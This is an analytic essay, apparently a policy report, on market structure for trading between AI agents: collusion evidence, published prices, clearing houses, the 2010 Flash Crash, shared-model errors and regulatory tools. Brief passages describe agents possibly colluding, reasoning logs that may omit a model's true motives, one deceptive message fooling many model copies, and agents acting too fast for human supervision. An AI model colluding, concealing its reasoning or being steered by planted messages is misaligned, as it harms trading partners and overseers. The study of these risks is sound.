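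To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs each supplier's prices over time, some idea of its costs, and an event that changes one supplier's price for a reason unrelated to the other suppliers. Suppose several suppliers charge $8 an hour, and one cuts its price to $6 because its electricity got cheaper. If the others drop to $6 and stay there, that looks like competition. It looks like punishment if they drop to $4 for three days and then everyone returns to $8, even though the first supplier's electricity is still cheap.

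High prices alone have become weaker evidence of collusion. According to Struski and colleagues, studies of language-model agents, including some from 2025, often interpret high prices and tiny price cuts as signs of collusion. But in their own auction, one-cent steps were just how the agents haggled. By the fifth round, the average price was 12% above the competitive level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% below it with GPT-5.4. A regulator who saw only Gemini's prices might suspect a cartel when the agents were just trading badly.

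A venue's records contain an agent's trades but not its reasons, which is the usual objection to relying on them. Because agents are software, an investigator could get around this by running a copy of a supplier's agent to see how it responds to a rival's price cut, much as Calvano and colleagues did. He would need the same model, the same instructions and whatever the agent remembered at the time, and only its owner or provider is likely to have kept those.

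Some models also write out their reasoning. Struski and colleagues analyzed this text and found that agents wrote less about strategy and more about urgency when they decided to accept a price instead of haggling further. Similar logs might show a supplier's agent choosing to match a rival's price to avoid a price war. But a model may leave out what drove its decision, so a log without such reasoning wouldn't clear the supplier.

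### When published prices help the sellers

Publishing prices helps buyers find a better deal, but it also helps a cartel catch members who cheat. For example, two suppliers might each sell 50 computing hours a day at $8 an hour. Each hour costs them $3, so each supplier makes $250 a day. One of them secretly offers $7 to 20 of the other's customers, who each buy one hour a day, and makes an extra $80 a day. If the other finds out, it starts a price war, and both charge $4 for three days. Each then makes $50 a day instead of $250, or $600 less over the three days.

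The secret discount is profitable only if it stays secret for at least eight days. It might stay secret that long in direct negotiation, because a supplier that loses some customers can't easily tell a rival's discount from a slow week. If a public record shows every sale within minutes, the discount isn't worth offering. Leaving the suppliers' names out of the record would do little to hide the discount, since with only two suppliers, each would know who had cut the price.

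Something like this seems to have happened in Denmark. In 1993 the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, according to a 1997 study by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard.

TRACE had the opposite effect, probably because bond customers could turn to many dealers. Concrete buyers have few suppliers in each area because concrete sets within hours and can't travel far. Bessembinder and colleagues also found that large bond dealers lost market share once publication began. The market for computing hours could resemble either one. Buyers can send data to distant suppliers, but a few companies might own most of the processors of a particular kind.

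Regulators can see prices without publishing them immediately. FINRA hid the exact size of very large bond trades and for a time delayed publishing some reports on riskier bonds. A two-week delay would make the secret discount on computing hours profitable again, at least until the suppliers agreed on longer price wars. It would also leave the pump maker's agent with two-week-old prices. It probably makes sense to publish prices quickly where many sellers compete and to delay publication where only a few do.

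### Operators that profit from volume

An exchange's operator has the best view of trading but usually earns more when people trade more, so it may not want to examine trades too closely. In the US, exchanges must also enforce securities law on their own members.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq's dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Every dealer could see the quotes on screen, but it was outsiders who asked why the dealers avoided half of the available prices. In 1996 the association that ran Nasdaq settled a case with the SEC and had to build an audit trail. According to the SEC, a settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build one too.

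Operators can also profit from the behavior an overseer is investigating. The firms that race in London and elsewhere pay exchanges for fast data feeds and for space close to the exchanges' computers. In agent commerce, a catalog looks more successful when it reports more payments, even if wallets are only paying themselves. Ling and colleagues could expose such payments on Base without an operator's permission because the blockchain is public.

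One remedy is to give the regulator its own copy of the data. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, with Congress funding the system, as Legis1 reports. The comment period runs until January 25, 2027. Nasdaq and Cboe, another exchange operator, support funding from Congress, which would relieve the industry of the cost. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the SEC's previous plan for dividing the costs but left the system itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

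### Trade that moves out of sight

Traders may respond to closer oversight by trading elsewhere, and they can have legitimate reasons to want privacy. If the pump maker needs 10,000 computing hours by Friday and places a public order, every supplier will know it can raise its price. Stock traders with this problem use dark pools, venues that hide offers until a trade takes place. In simulations by Aldridge, traders were 17% better off overall in a dark pool than on an exchange with visible offers.

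Rules against secret trading can push it into similar venues under another name. After the European Union limited dark trading, some frequent call markets there grew enough for the EU's markets regulator to investigate. Aldridge reports that 99.9% of the orders in them took their price from another market, so they set hardly any prices of their own.

A reporting duty is harder to escape if it applies to the trader rather than the venue. Bond dealers had to report to TRACE no matter how they found their customers, and the value of trading held up. But an agent can open an account in another country more easily than a bond dealer can move its business there, so the duty would probably have to fall on the principal or the company that provides the agent.

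### The danger of a complete record

The records that help an investigator most would also be valuable to a thief. Suppliers who obtained the pump maker's failed bids, for example, could see how much it was prepared to pay. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and other financial firms, calls the Consolidated Audit Trail "a rich target for hackers".

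Officials could misuse it too. The SEC has asked the public how to stop its own staff, or an exchange's, from targeting people out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Opponents have challenged the system in court as unconstitutional. One of them, in the Washington Examiner's *The SEC's CAT has hidden in alleys long enough* (July 2026), calls it an "invasive database of Americans' personal information". By then, the SEC had dropped the requirement to collect names, addresses and years of birth.

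The audit trail now identifies each customer by a code. The broker scrambles the customer's Social Security number before sending it, and a separate system scrambles the result again. Regulators can follow a customer across brokers and exchanges, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. A record of agents' trades could identify principals the same way, with the agents' providers keeping the names.

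This makes the central record safer, but brokers still have to send the names when asked. They usually have ten business days to reply, and they do so through the older system for completed trades. An industry group told the SEC that a single reply can contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

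## Whether central venues make failures larger

A central venue makes some failures larger and others smaller. When the only exchange breaks down, everyone has to stop trading, but a clearing house can absorb a bankruptcy that might otherwise ruin one firm after another. If thousands of agents run on the same model, they can also all make the same mistake at once, wherever they trade.

| Failure | One exchange | Several venues | Direct negotiation |
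| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The venue stops working | All trading stops | Traders go to the other venues, unless those have failed too | There is no venue to stop, but shared email, cloud and payment services can |
| A large trader defaults | The clearing house absorbs the loss, if it can | Separate clearing houses each absorb part, but fewer debts cancel | Trading partners take the loss and may default too |
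| Many agents make the same mistake | The price moves for everyone, and everyone can see it | The same mistake appears on every venue | Many firms make bad deals, perhaps without noticing |
| Someone manipulates an agent | False orders mislead everyone who follows the price | Prices elsewhere offer a check | Messages can pass false claims from agent to agent |

The second row assumes that only the exchanges have clearing houses. Clearing houses can also guarantee deals that people negotiate directly, as they do for most interest-rate derivatives.

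### When a venue stops working

A hardware fault closed the Tokyo Stock Exchange for a whole day in October 2020, stopping most trading in Japanese shares. When a technical problem halted the New York Stock Exchange for about three and a half hours in July 2015, people kept trading NYSE-listed shares elsewhere.

Extra venues help less if they all depend on the same service. Suppose three exchanges for computing hours each break down independently on one day in 100. All three will be down together on one day in a million. If they also share a cloud service that fails on one day in 1,000, the whole market will be down about a thousand times as often. Banks already have this problem. Customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut all reported trouble during a Google Cloud outage in October 2026, according to *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026).

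Direct negotiation also depends on shared services. Microsoft's office software failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes on November 12 and 13, 2026, by the company's preliminary estimate (EconoTimes, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*, 2026). The outage-tracking site Downdetector logged about 200,000 reports, and some trading desks had to check trades by phone (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks*, 2026). The outage also disrupted trading in structured notes, investments that banks tailor to clients. These deals need a lot of paperwork, and the documents were stuck in outboxes (Lai, Wang and colleagues, *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading*, 2026).

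*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI among the organizations that the Microsoft outage affected. A trader without email can still negotiate by phone, but an agent whose model is offline can't negotiate unless its owner has arranged a substitute.

A fault at one payment company can also delay payments for other companies' customers. In November 2026, a software problem at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments involving other banks (Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (2026)). A fault at Coinbase could similarly delay payments in agent commerce, since Coinbase relays most x402 payments on Base. A seller that had never set up its own payment checks would have to wait or find another facilitator.

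### How a clearing house handles a default

A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, which matters most for deals that take time to complete. Once an agent has paid five cents for today's steel prices and received them, neither side owes the other anything. But if the pump maker buys computing hours for delivery next month, either side could go bankrupt before then.

The clearing house protects itself by collecting a deposit, called initial margin, from each member. It also has members settle up, usually at least once a day. A member whose contracts have lost value pays the difference to the clearing house, which passes the money to those on the other side. The deposit therefore has to cover only the losses that might build up between a member's last payment and the moment the clearing house gets rid of that member's contracts. Members also pay into a shared default fund.

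Suppose a reseller has agreed to buy 10,000 computing hours at $5 each. Overnight the price falls to $2 and the reseller goes bankrupt. The clearing house still has to buy the hours at $5 and can resell them for only $2, so it loses $30,000. To cover the loss, it first uses the reseller's $15,000 in margin and $2,000 contribution to the default fund, then $3,000 of its own capital. The other members' contributions to the fund cover the last $10,000.

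If the fund ran out, the clearing house could demand more from its members or pay less to those who had gained from the price change. If that wasn't enough, it would fail too.

When one member of a clearing house defaults, the other members sometimes have to cover the loss. In 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the other members lost about €107 million from the default fund.

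### Debts that cancel out

A clearing house can also reduce potential losses through netting, which cancels what each firm owes against what it is owed. Suppose A owes B $10, B owes C $10 and C owes A $10. If C goes bankrupt, A doesn't get its money and may be unable to pay B. If all three debts are in one clearing house, they cancel out, and C's bankruptcy costs A and B nothing.

Suppose one clearing house handles the first two debts and another handles the third. At the first, B's debts cancel, leaving A owing $10 and C owed $10. At the second, C owes $10 and A is owed $10. Together the firms owe $20. If C goes bankrupt, the second clearing house is short $10, while the first must still pay $10 to C's creditors. With a separate clearing house for each debt, nothing cancels and the firms owe the full $30. If every clearing house required a 20% deposit, the firms would set aside nothing with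 one clearing house, $4 with two and $6 with three.

Agents might be able to cancel such a loop without a clearing house, as banks already do with derivatives through "portfolio compression". But A's agent can't see that B owes C money, so somebody would still have to collect all three parties' records.

### When a clearing house adds to the risk

A clearing house can also separate debts that would otherwise cancel out. Say A owes B $10 for computing hours and B owes A $10 for data storage. If they deal directly, their contract can let them offset the two debts. If computing moves to a clearing house and storage doesn't, A owes the clearing house $10 and B still owes A $10, so A stands to lose $10 if B goes bankrupt.

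Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, work out when clearing does more good than harm. In the simplest version of their model, *N* firms all trade *K* kinds of contract with one another. The debts are random and independent, with the same typical size. Moving one kind of contract to a clearing house reduces the firms' average exposure, before margin, only if

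*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1))

With two kinds of contract, at least seven firms have to take part. With five kinds, it takes 19.

The formula holds because independent debts partly cancel. If A and B have *K* such debts between them, their net debt grows only with √*K*. A firm that deals directly with *N* − 1 others therefore has an average exposure of (*N* − 1)√*K*, ignoring a constant factor. If one kind of contract moves to a clearing house, the firm's exposure to its partners falls to (*N* − 1)√(*K* − 1), but the firm gains an exposure of √(*N* − 1) to the clearing house. The table shows the result for ten firms and five kinds of contract.

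| Arrangement | Average exposure | Compared with direct dealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All contracts direct | 9√5 = 20.1 | 100% |
| One kind in a clearing house | 9√4 + √9 = 21.0 | 104% |
| Each kind in its own clearing house | 5√9 = 15.0 | 75% |
| All kinds in one clearing house | √45 = 6.7 | 33% |

In this example, clearing one kind of contract leaves firms slightly more exposed than clearing none, while a single clearing house for every kind removes two-thirds of the exposure. Duffie and Zhu also find that separate clearing houses for different kinds of contract always leave firms more exposed than one for all of them.

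*Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the model to less regular patterns of trade. When a few dealers trade many kinds of contract, clearing one kind centrally raises both the average exposure and how much it varies. In some intermediate cases, the average rises but the variation falls. Firms might reasonably accept this, since unusually large losses are what bankrupt them.

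In agent commerce, the effect of a clearing house would depend largely on how many firms held most of the contracts. It would probably start by clearing a uniform product, such as computing hours, and leave out storage, data and custom work. Clearing that one product would still reduce firms' exposure to one another if thousands of them all traded together. But if a dozen resellers held most of the contracts, it would reduce their exposure only if they traded no more than three kinds of contract.

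### The lesson of 2008, and its limit

In 2008 most credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults, were private contracts between two firms. The insurer AIG had sold such contracts covering hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. A bank that had bought some knew what AIG might owe it, but not what AIG might owe everyone else, so it couldn't judge whether AIG could pay. The US government rescued AIG that September. *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets* (Pirrong, 2009) recounts how the failures of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG increased concern about these contracts.

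A clearing house would have seen AIG's cleared positions grow and asked for more margin. But if a clearing house fails, all of its members lose their protection at once. In October 1987, after share prices crashed, Hong Kong's futures exchange closed for four days, and the corporation that guaranteed its trades needed a rescue. Even a sound clearing house can worsen a crisis. When prices swing sharply, it may raise margin for all members on the same day, and those who have to sell assets to pay will push prices further.

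A clearing house also needs to know what a contract is worth to decide how much margin to collect. Computing hours are fairly easy to value if they trade every day, but a half-finished translation is much harder, so custom work would probably still leave private debts that no outsider could add up.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash is useful for comparing market structures because it began on a single exchange and spread to a market with dozens of venues. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

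The exchange was the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors trade the E-mini, a contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

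But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell in a fraction of a second, bought some of the first contracts and soon began to resell them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

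At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it did at the start of each trading day, so it briefly became a call market. The price began to recover, even though the mutual fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

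There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Some traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares used software that paused their trading when prices moved too far. So many paused or withdrew around 2:45 that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell those shares were then matched with bids of a penny, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

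### What the venues caused, spread and stopped

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats the crash as a warning about AI agents and repeats the common explanation that trading algorithms triggered it. That explanation fits the mutual fund company's program. But Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade, find no significant change in how high-frequency traders responded as the price fell. Those traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and together with slower market makers they held at most 6,000, or 8% of what the company wanted to sell. Someone testing the high-frequency traders' programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong.

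The futures exchange didn't cause the sale, though continuous trading let the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Because all E-mini trading happened in one place, a single pause could stop it, and the official account suggests that the pause helped end the fall.

Nobody could do the same for shares, which traded on dozens of venues and through over 200 brokers that filled customers' orders themselves (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*). The New York Stock Exchange's "go slow" periods for individual shares became more frequent that afternoon (minutes by the SEC and CFTC, 2010), while other venues carried on as normal. The regulators' preliminary findings suggested that this mismatch may have worsened the shortage of buyers (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

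In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that the split between markets made the crash worse. Some traders normally buy where a price is low and resell where it is higher. Menkveld (2017) explains that when they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. The shares whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash, according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine.

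If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the links between markets carried the selling from futures to shares, but while the links worked, they also brought in buyers from elsewhere.

The exchanges and FINRA canceled the most extreme trades after the market closed. Schapiro acknowledges that they chose the 60% cutoff after the trades had happened, so people who had sold at 61% below the earlier price got their shares back, while those who had sold at 59% below did not. If the traders had negotiated directly, no operator could have canceled thousands of trades at once, but one careless seller also couldn't have dragged down a public price. A program told to sell at any price would have lost its owner money in one deal after another, with less effect on everyone else.

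### Many agents, one model

Individual agents' mistakes matter less if they cancel out. Hadfield and Koh point out that this requires a large market in which the agents' errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. The errors are unlikely to meet both of these conditions if many firms use copies of the same agent.

Suppose 1,000 agents estimate the value of a computing hour, and each is typically off by $1. If *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors and *n* is the number of agents, the typical error of their average is

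$1 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The average is off by about 3 cents if the agents' errors are independent, but by 55 cents if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Adding more agents hardly reduces that larger error.

Dividing the agents among ten venues hardly helps either. The average on each venue would still be off by about 55 cents, nearly always in the same direction as on the others. Running a quarter of the agents on each of four unrelated models would help more, cutting the overall error to about 28 cents. That estimate is probably optimistic, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. But in the auction run by Struski and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices ended up too high and GPT-5.4's too low, so some errors might cancel in a mixed market.

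Giving agents different instructions may not make them different enough, since instructions about negotiating style had no measurable effect in Project Deal. But firms differ in what they need and how much they can pay, so agents running the same model won't always want the same thing. So far, little direct evidence shows how much these differences would protect a real market.

Agents could do as much harm by all becoming cautious at once as by all making the same mistake. In the 2010 flash crash, each firm had a sensible reason to let its software pause, but buyers disappeared when many firms paused together. If a popular model makes agents stop buying whenever a price looks odd, a small drop in the price of computing hours could become a large one.

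Shared models can therefore make direct dealing fragile too, and choosing the right venue removes only part of the risk. But the venue affects how soon people notice a mistake and who pays for it. Suppose a thousand agents overrate a supplier that is close to bankruptcy. On an exchange that listed the supplier's hours separately, the price would rise, and a trader using another model could profit by betting that it would fall. If the agents bought directly, each firm would see only its own deal and might learn of the problem only when the supplier closed.

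A clearing house could spread the loss after the collapse, provided that its members were not all in trouble for the same reason. When a price falls, sellers who fixed a higher price in advance gain what the buyers lose, so a price mistake alone can't ruin both sides. A supplier that takes the money and delivers nothing is worse, because no other member gains what the buyers lose. If many members had also lent to that supplier or relied on its machines, they might be unable to refill the default fund.

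### One false message

A dishonest trader may be able to fool many agents at once. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices crashed briefly, in one of several flash crashes listed by INSEAD Knowledge. The traders were on different venues, but many were following the same news.

An exchange that accepts only prices and quantities leaves no room for hidden instructions, but spoofing can still move its price and mislead every agent that relies on that price. Having several independent venues offers some protection because an agent can compare their prices, but this doesn't work if the other venues copy the false price.

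Direct negotiation gives cheats more opportunities, because agents have to read one another's messages, which can contain tricks like those in *Magentic Marketplace*. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. Its effects could also spread from one agent to another. If a false safety certificate fools the pump maker's translation agent, that agent might recommend the subcontractor to other agents, which would trust the recommendation more than the certificate.

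The structure of the market and the variety of models protect against different failures. When agents run on several models, it is harder for one message to fool them all, but that variety doesn't help if every agent trusts the same reputation register and someone falsifies it.

### Faster than people can react

The worst of the fall in E-mini prices took four and a half minutes, which is hardly enough time for a committee to meet. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people will often be unable to supervise agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They also expect bargaining between agents to get faster, so this problem wouldn't be limited to exchanges. For example, a thousand agents could sign bad contracts with one supplier before anyone at their firms had read the first one.

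Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating agents' markets from the rest of the economy, perhaps with a currency that only agents use. A crash in that currency would do less damage outside those markets. They accept that complete separation would make the markets useless, and that no single company or government controls how separate the markets are.

Separation also has a drawback, as the Flash Crash showed. If the price of computing hours fell from $5 to $1 in the agents' market, outside buyers could help stop the fall, but only if they could get in quickly. A barrier that slowed the spread of the crash would also slow those buyers. A separate currency also wouldn't protect the pump maker if its supplier failed on Thursday, because the pump maker would still need the stress simulation by Friday.

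## What regulators can do under each structure

Regulators have the most direct tools on an exchange, because its operator can refuse, pause or cancel trades for everyone. When agents negotiate directly, regulators have to work through the people behind the agents and the companies that move the money. Regulators can also change the structure by ordering some trade onto regulated venues. After the US did this with swaps, dealers competed harder, but customers hardly used the new order books. A more basic obstacle is that most tools for exchanges belong to financial law, and some of what agents might trade, such as an hour of computing, isn't a financial product.

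### Controls at an exchange

A license lets a regulator supervise one operator instead of thousands of agents. Kalshi, which runs an order book for contracts on future events, has had approval from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, since November 2020, as Aldridge notes. The regulator has to understand the operator's rules, finances and software, but not every trader's business. An operator can sometimes avoid this supervision by moving abroad or designing a venue that falls just outside the legal definition of an exchange.

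Admission rules determine who may trade and what checks their orders must pass. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that makes stockbrokers check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. Two years later, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate checks. An agent's provider could check the agent's orders in the same way. If the pump maker never needs more than 50 computing hours a day, the provider can block an order for 50,000. An agent could also place 1,000 orders for 50 hours each by mistake, so the limit has to cover the daily total.

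Trading halts need little more than price data, and the five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 seems to have helped. But traders who know what triggers a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China began stopping share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The rule closed the market early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour, and regulators dropped it. Agents could react to an approaching threshold much faster than people can, so a trigger that is hard to predict might work better in markets where agents trade.

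A position limit caps how much one trader may hold. Suppose an exchange has 1,000 hours for delivery on Friday. A speculator who bought 900 could charge the pump maker almost anything, and a limit of 100 would prevent that. But the operator needs to know who controls each account, since the speculator could have ten agents buy 90 hours each under different names. The operator also can't count hours that the speculator buys privately.

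Order-to-trade limits, which EU law requires stock exchanges to have, cap how many orders a trader may send for each completed trade. They make spoofing harder, but they can also penalize agents that haggle a cent at a time, as GPT-5.4 agents did in the auction run by Struski and colleagues. A larger minimum step between offers would probably curb such haggling with less harm. Traders can also lower their ratio of orders to trades by trading with themselves, as many wallets on Base already do for other reasons.

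### Reaching the people behind the agents

Without an exchange operator, the law has to reach whoever sent the agent. Hadfield and Koh suggest that any agent that makes contracts may need a registered owner, an identified person or firm responsible for everything the agent does. They compare this with companies, which have to register with a US state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Such a rule would partly enforce itself, because a translator, for example, wouldn't want to work for an agent that no court could make pay. It would do little for five-cent purchases, because nobody would sue over so small a sum.

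Software could check credentials even for small purchases. In the system that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a marketplace might sign a statement that a translation agent has completed 200 jobs. The agent keeps the statement and shows it to the pump maker's agent, which can verify the signature. Regulators could revoke a cheat's credentials, and Tomašev and colleagues mention that a law might even ban trade with unregistered agents. But the pump maker still has to trust whoever signed the statement, and cheats could rent a registered agent's identity. The same proposal also includes an identity method that needs no registration, for agents that exist for a single task.

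Permanent records have drawbacks too. Hadfield and Koh point out that most business may go to a few agents with long, favorable histories. If agents can falsify their records, cooperation may fail altogether. In a model by Pei that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down among traders who stay in the market for a long time.

Registration identifies a defendant but doesn't determine whether the defendant should pay. Courts seldom hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and a principal usually answers only for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Hadfield and Koh doubt that these rules will work when the instruction is as vague as "go make $1 million". A principal can at least set its agent's budget. But the developer may be the only one able to fix a flaw that affects every firm using the model, and would have little reason to if the principals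 paid for all the damage.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend treating agents that act together as one accountable body, as the law treats a corporation. If a wrong instruction in the pump manual injured a mechanic, he could claim from the group without proving whether the translator or its subcontractor made the error. However, agents that worked together for ten minutes have no shared bank account. One of their principals would presumably have to pay the full claim and then recover the others' shares, so large firms might refuse to work with small ones that couldn't pay theirs.

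Standard contracts take less work because nobody has to monitor the trades. ISDA publishes the master agreement that most swap dealers use, and a similar contract for agents could specify who corrects mistakes, what counts as delivery and which court or arbitrator decides disputes. But a firm with strong bargaining power can insist on its own terms unless the law makes some of the standard ones compulsory.

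Payment is the most likely chokepoint, a point where whoever is in control can watch or stop much of the trade. A seller can check x402 payments itself, so a block by Coinbase would be fairly easy to avoid. Circle has more power, because nearly all the money moves in USDC, which Circle can freeze at any address. But Circle can't tell from a payment whether an agent bought steel prices or stolen data, and a freeze stops an address's legitimate purchases too. The agent's owner could also switch to another currency.

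### When trade is spread among venues

With many venues, regulators first need common reports, and then a way to act on every venue at once. After the Flash Crash, US regulators required all stock venues to pause trading in a stock together. If a large company's share price hits a limit, usually 5% from its recent average, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops everywhere for five minutes. On August 24, 2015, the rule caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders then struggled to price some funds because the shares in them had stopped trading. In agent commerce, someone would also have to decide which goods on different venues count as the same, and agents could keep dealing directly with each other during a pause.

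Competition authorities could also make it easier to change venues. A portability rule would let the pump maker take its agent's memory to a new provider, but the old provider might technically comply by exporting only a list of purchases, leaving out what the agent had inferred from them. Tomašev and colleagues want open standards so that agents can find one another, negotiate and pay across platforms rather than being confined to "walled gardens".

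A duty to admit outside agents would go further. European banks must already give licensed payment firms access to a customer's account if the customer agrees, and those firms must identify themselves. Shops have no equivalent duty. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize its shopping agent and block it. A law could require agents to carry such a label and forbid shops from blocking them. But a shop that can recognize agents can also show them higher prices, so a regulator would have to make test purchases to compare what agents and people pay.

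| Structure | Tool | Who enforces it | What they need to know | How to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange | License | Regulator | Operator's rules and finances | Move abroad |
| Exchange | Admission checks | Operator, broker or agent provider | Each principal's normal needs | Split orders among accounts |
| Exchange | Trading halt | Operator | Prices and orders | Sell before it starts |
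| Exchange | Position limit | Operator or regulator | Who owns each account | Use several names |
| Exchange | Order-to-trade limit | Operator | Orders and trades per trader | Trade with oneself |
| Direct | Registration | Courts and trading partners | Who owns each agent | Rent an identity |
| Direct | Liability | Courts | Who caused the harm | Have no assets to seize |
| Direct | Standard contract | Courts or arbitrators | The agreed terms | Insist on other terms |
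| Direct | Payment controls | Payment company or currency issuer | Which wallets to block | Change wallet or currency |
| Many venues | Common reporting | Regulator | Shared formats and identities | Trade outside the system |
| Many venues | Joint halt | Regulator and all venues | Which goods are the same | Deal directly |
| Many venues | Portability | Competition authority | What the agent has stored | Export useless data |
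| Many venues | Duty to admit agents | Competition authority | How people and agents fare | Slow agents down or charge them more |

False names defeat several of these tools, so a register of agents' owners would be useful under any structure.

### Ordering trade onto regulated venues

Besides public reporting, the Dodd-Frank Act required traders to use regulated venues, called swap execution facilities, for the most standard swaps. Venues must offer an order book for these swaps, which the CFTC calls "Required Transactions". They may also let customers request quotes, but each request must go to at least three participants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) specifies that these participants must not be controlled by the customer or by one another. ISDA's *Sometimes More Is Less* (2013) recounts that the CFTC first proposed a minimum of five quotes, then settled for two, rising later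 to three. The obligation to use these venues began in February 2014.

Customers benefited in the interest-rate swap market. *Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2016) compared dollar swaps under the rule with euro swaps, most of whose traders the rule didn't cover. The dollar swaps became 12% to 19% easier to trade on several measures, which saved investors about $3 million to $6 million a day. Active US customers also began trading with more dealers.

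The rule applied to US firms wherever they traded, so a US firm couldn't avoid it by trading with a foreign one. But the big dealers had offices on both sides of the Atlantic, and they moved most of their euro trading with one another to their offices outside the US. As they did, trades between US and non-US dealers fell abruptly from 20% of euro swap volume to 5%. Benos and colleagues think the dealers moved to keep newcomers out, because on a US venue they could no longer easily choose whom to deal with.

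*Swap trading after Dodd-Frank* (Riggs, Onur and colleagues, 2020) examines what customers did once they were on the venues. It uses every message about eight credit derivatives from the two largest venues for customers in May 2016, except those for very large trades, which the rule exempts. A customer typically began by asking for dealers' approximate prices and got about 17 quotes. It could then accept one dealer's quote, ask several dealers for firm ones, or use the order book.

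Customers accepted a single dealer's quote in 61% of trades and asked several dealers in 36%. Only 3% of trades took place on the order book. Even when customers asked several dealers, they asked only about four on average. (The opening request went to many dealers at once, which presumably satisfied the three-quote rule for customers who then chose one.)

Riggs and colleagues explain this partly by the winner's curse. Suppose the pump maker wants to sell 100 spare computing hours and asks ten resellers for bids. The highest bidder will suspect that the other nine bid less because they already have too many hours, which would make the 100 hours hard to resell. The more resellers the pump maker asks, the stronger this suspicion becomes, so each bids more cautiously or doesn't reply. In the swap data, about 90% of dealers replied when a customer asked three to five of them, and about 80% when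 it asked more. Customers also favored dealers they already knew, especially those who cleared their trades. Agents would make it easier to ask one more dealer, but they wouldn't remove the winner's curse.

Another drawback of the order books was that each side learned the other's name after the trade. The CFTC later restricted this practice, but customers still made little use of order books years after the rule took effect.

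Most of this trade was still direct negotiation by Neeman and Vulkan's definition, even though the law had moved it to a central place. But customers could compare many prices before they revealed what they wanted, and trading costs in these contracts were very low, so the rule wasn't a failure. A regulator that wants more competition may not need to force everyone to accept one price.

### Which goods could such a rule cover?

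For swaps, a venue usually starts the process by telling the CFTC that a contract is ready for compulsory venue trading. The CFTC then reviews the claim, looking at how much and how often the contract trades. The venue therefore starts a process whose result earns it fees. Bloomberg's venue handled 71% of trading in index credit derivatives in May 2016, so the fees can go largely to one operator.

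The number of trades doesn't have to be large. The eight contracts that Riggs and colleagues studied averaged only about 50 trades a day each across the two venues. But the average order was $21 million, so even an expensive venue added little to the cost of a trade. For a five-cent purchase of steel price data, sending three requests and recording the replies could cost more than the buyer would save.

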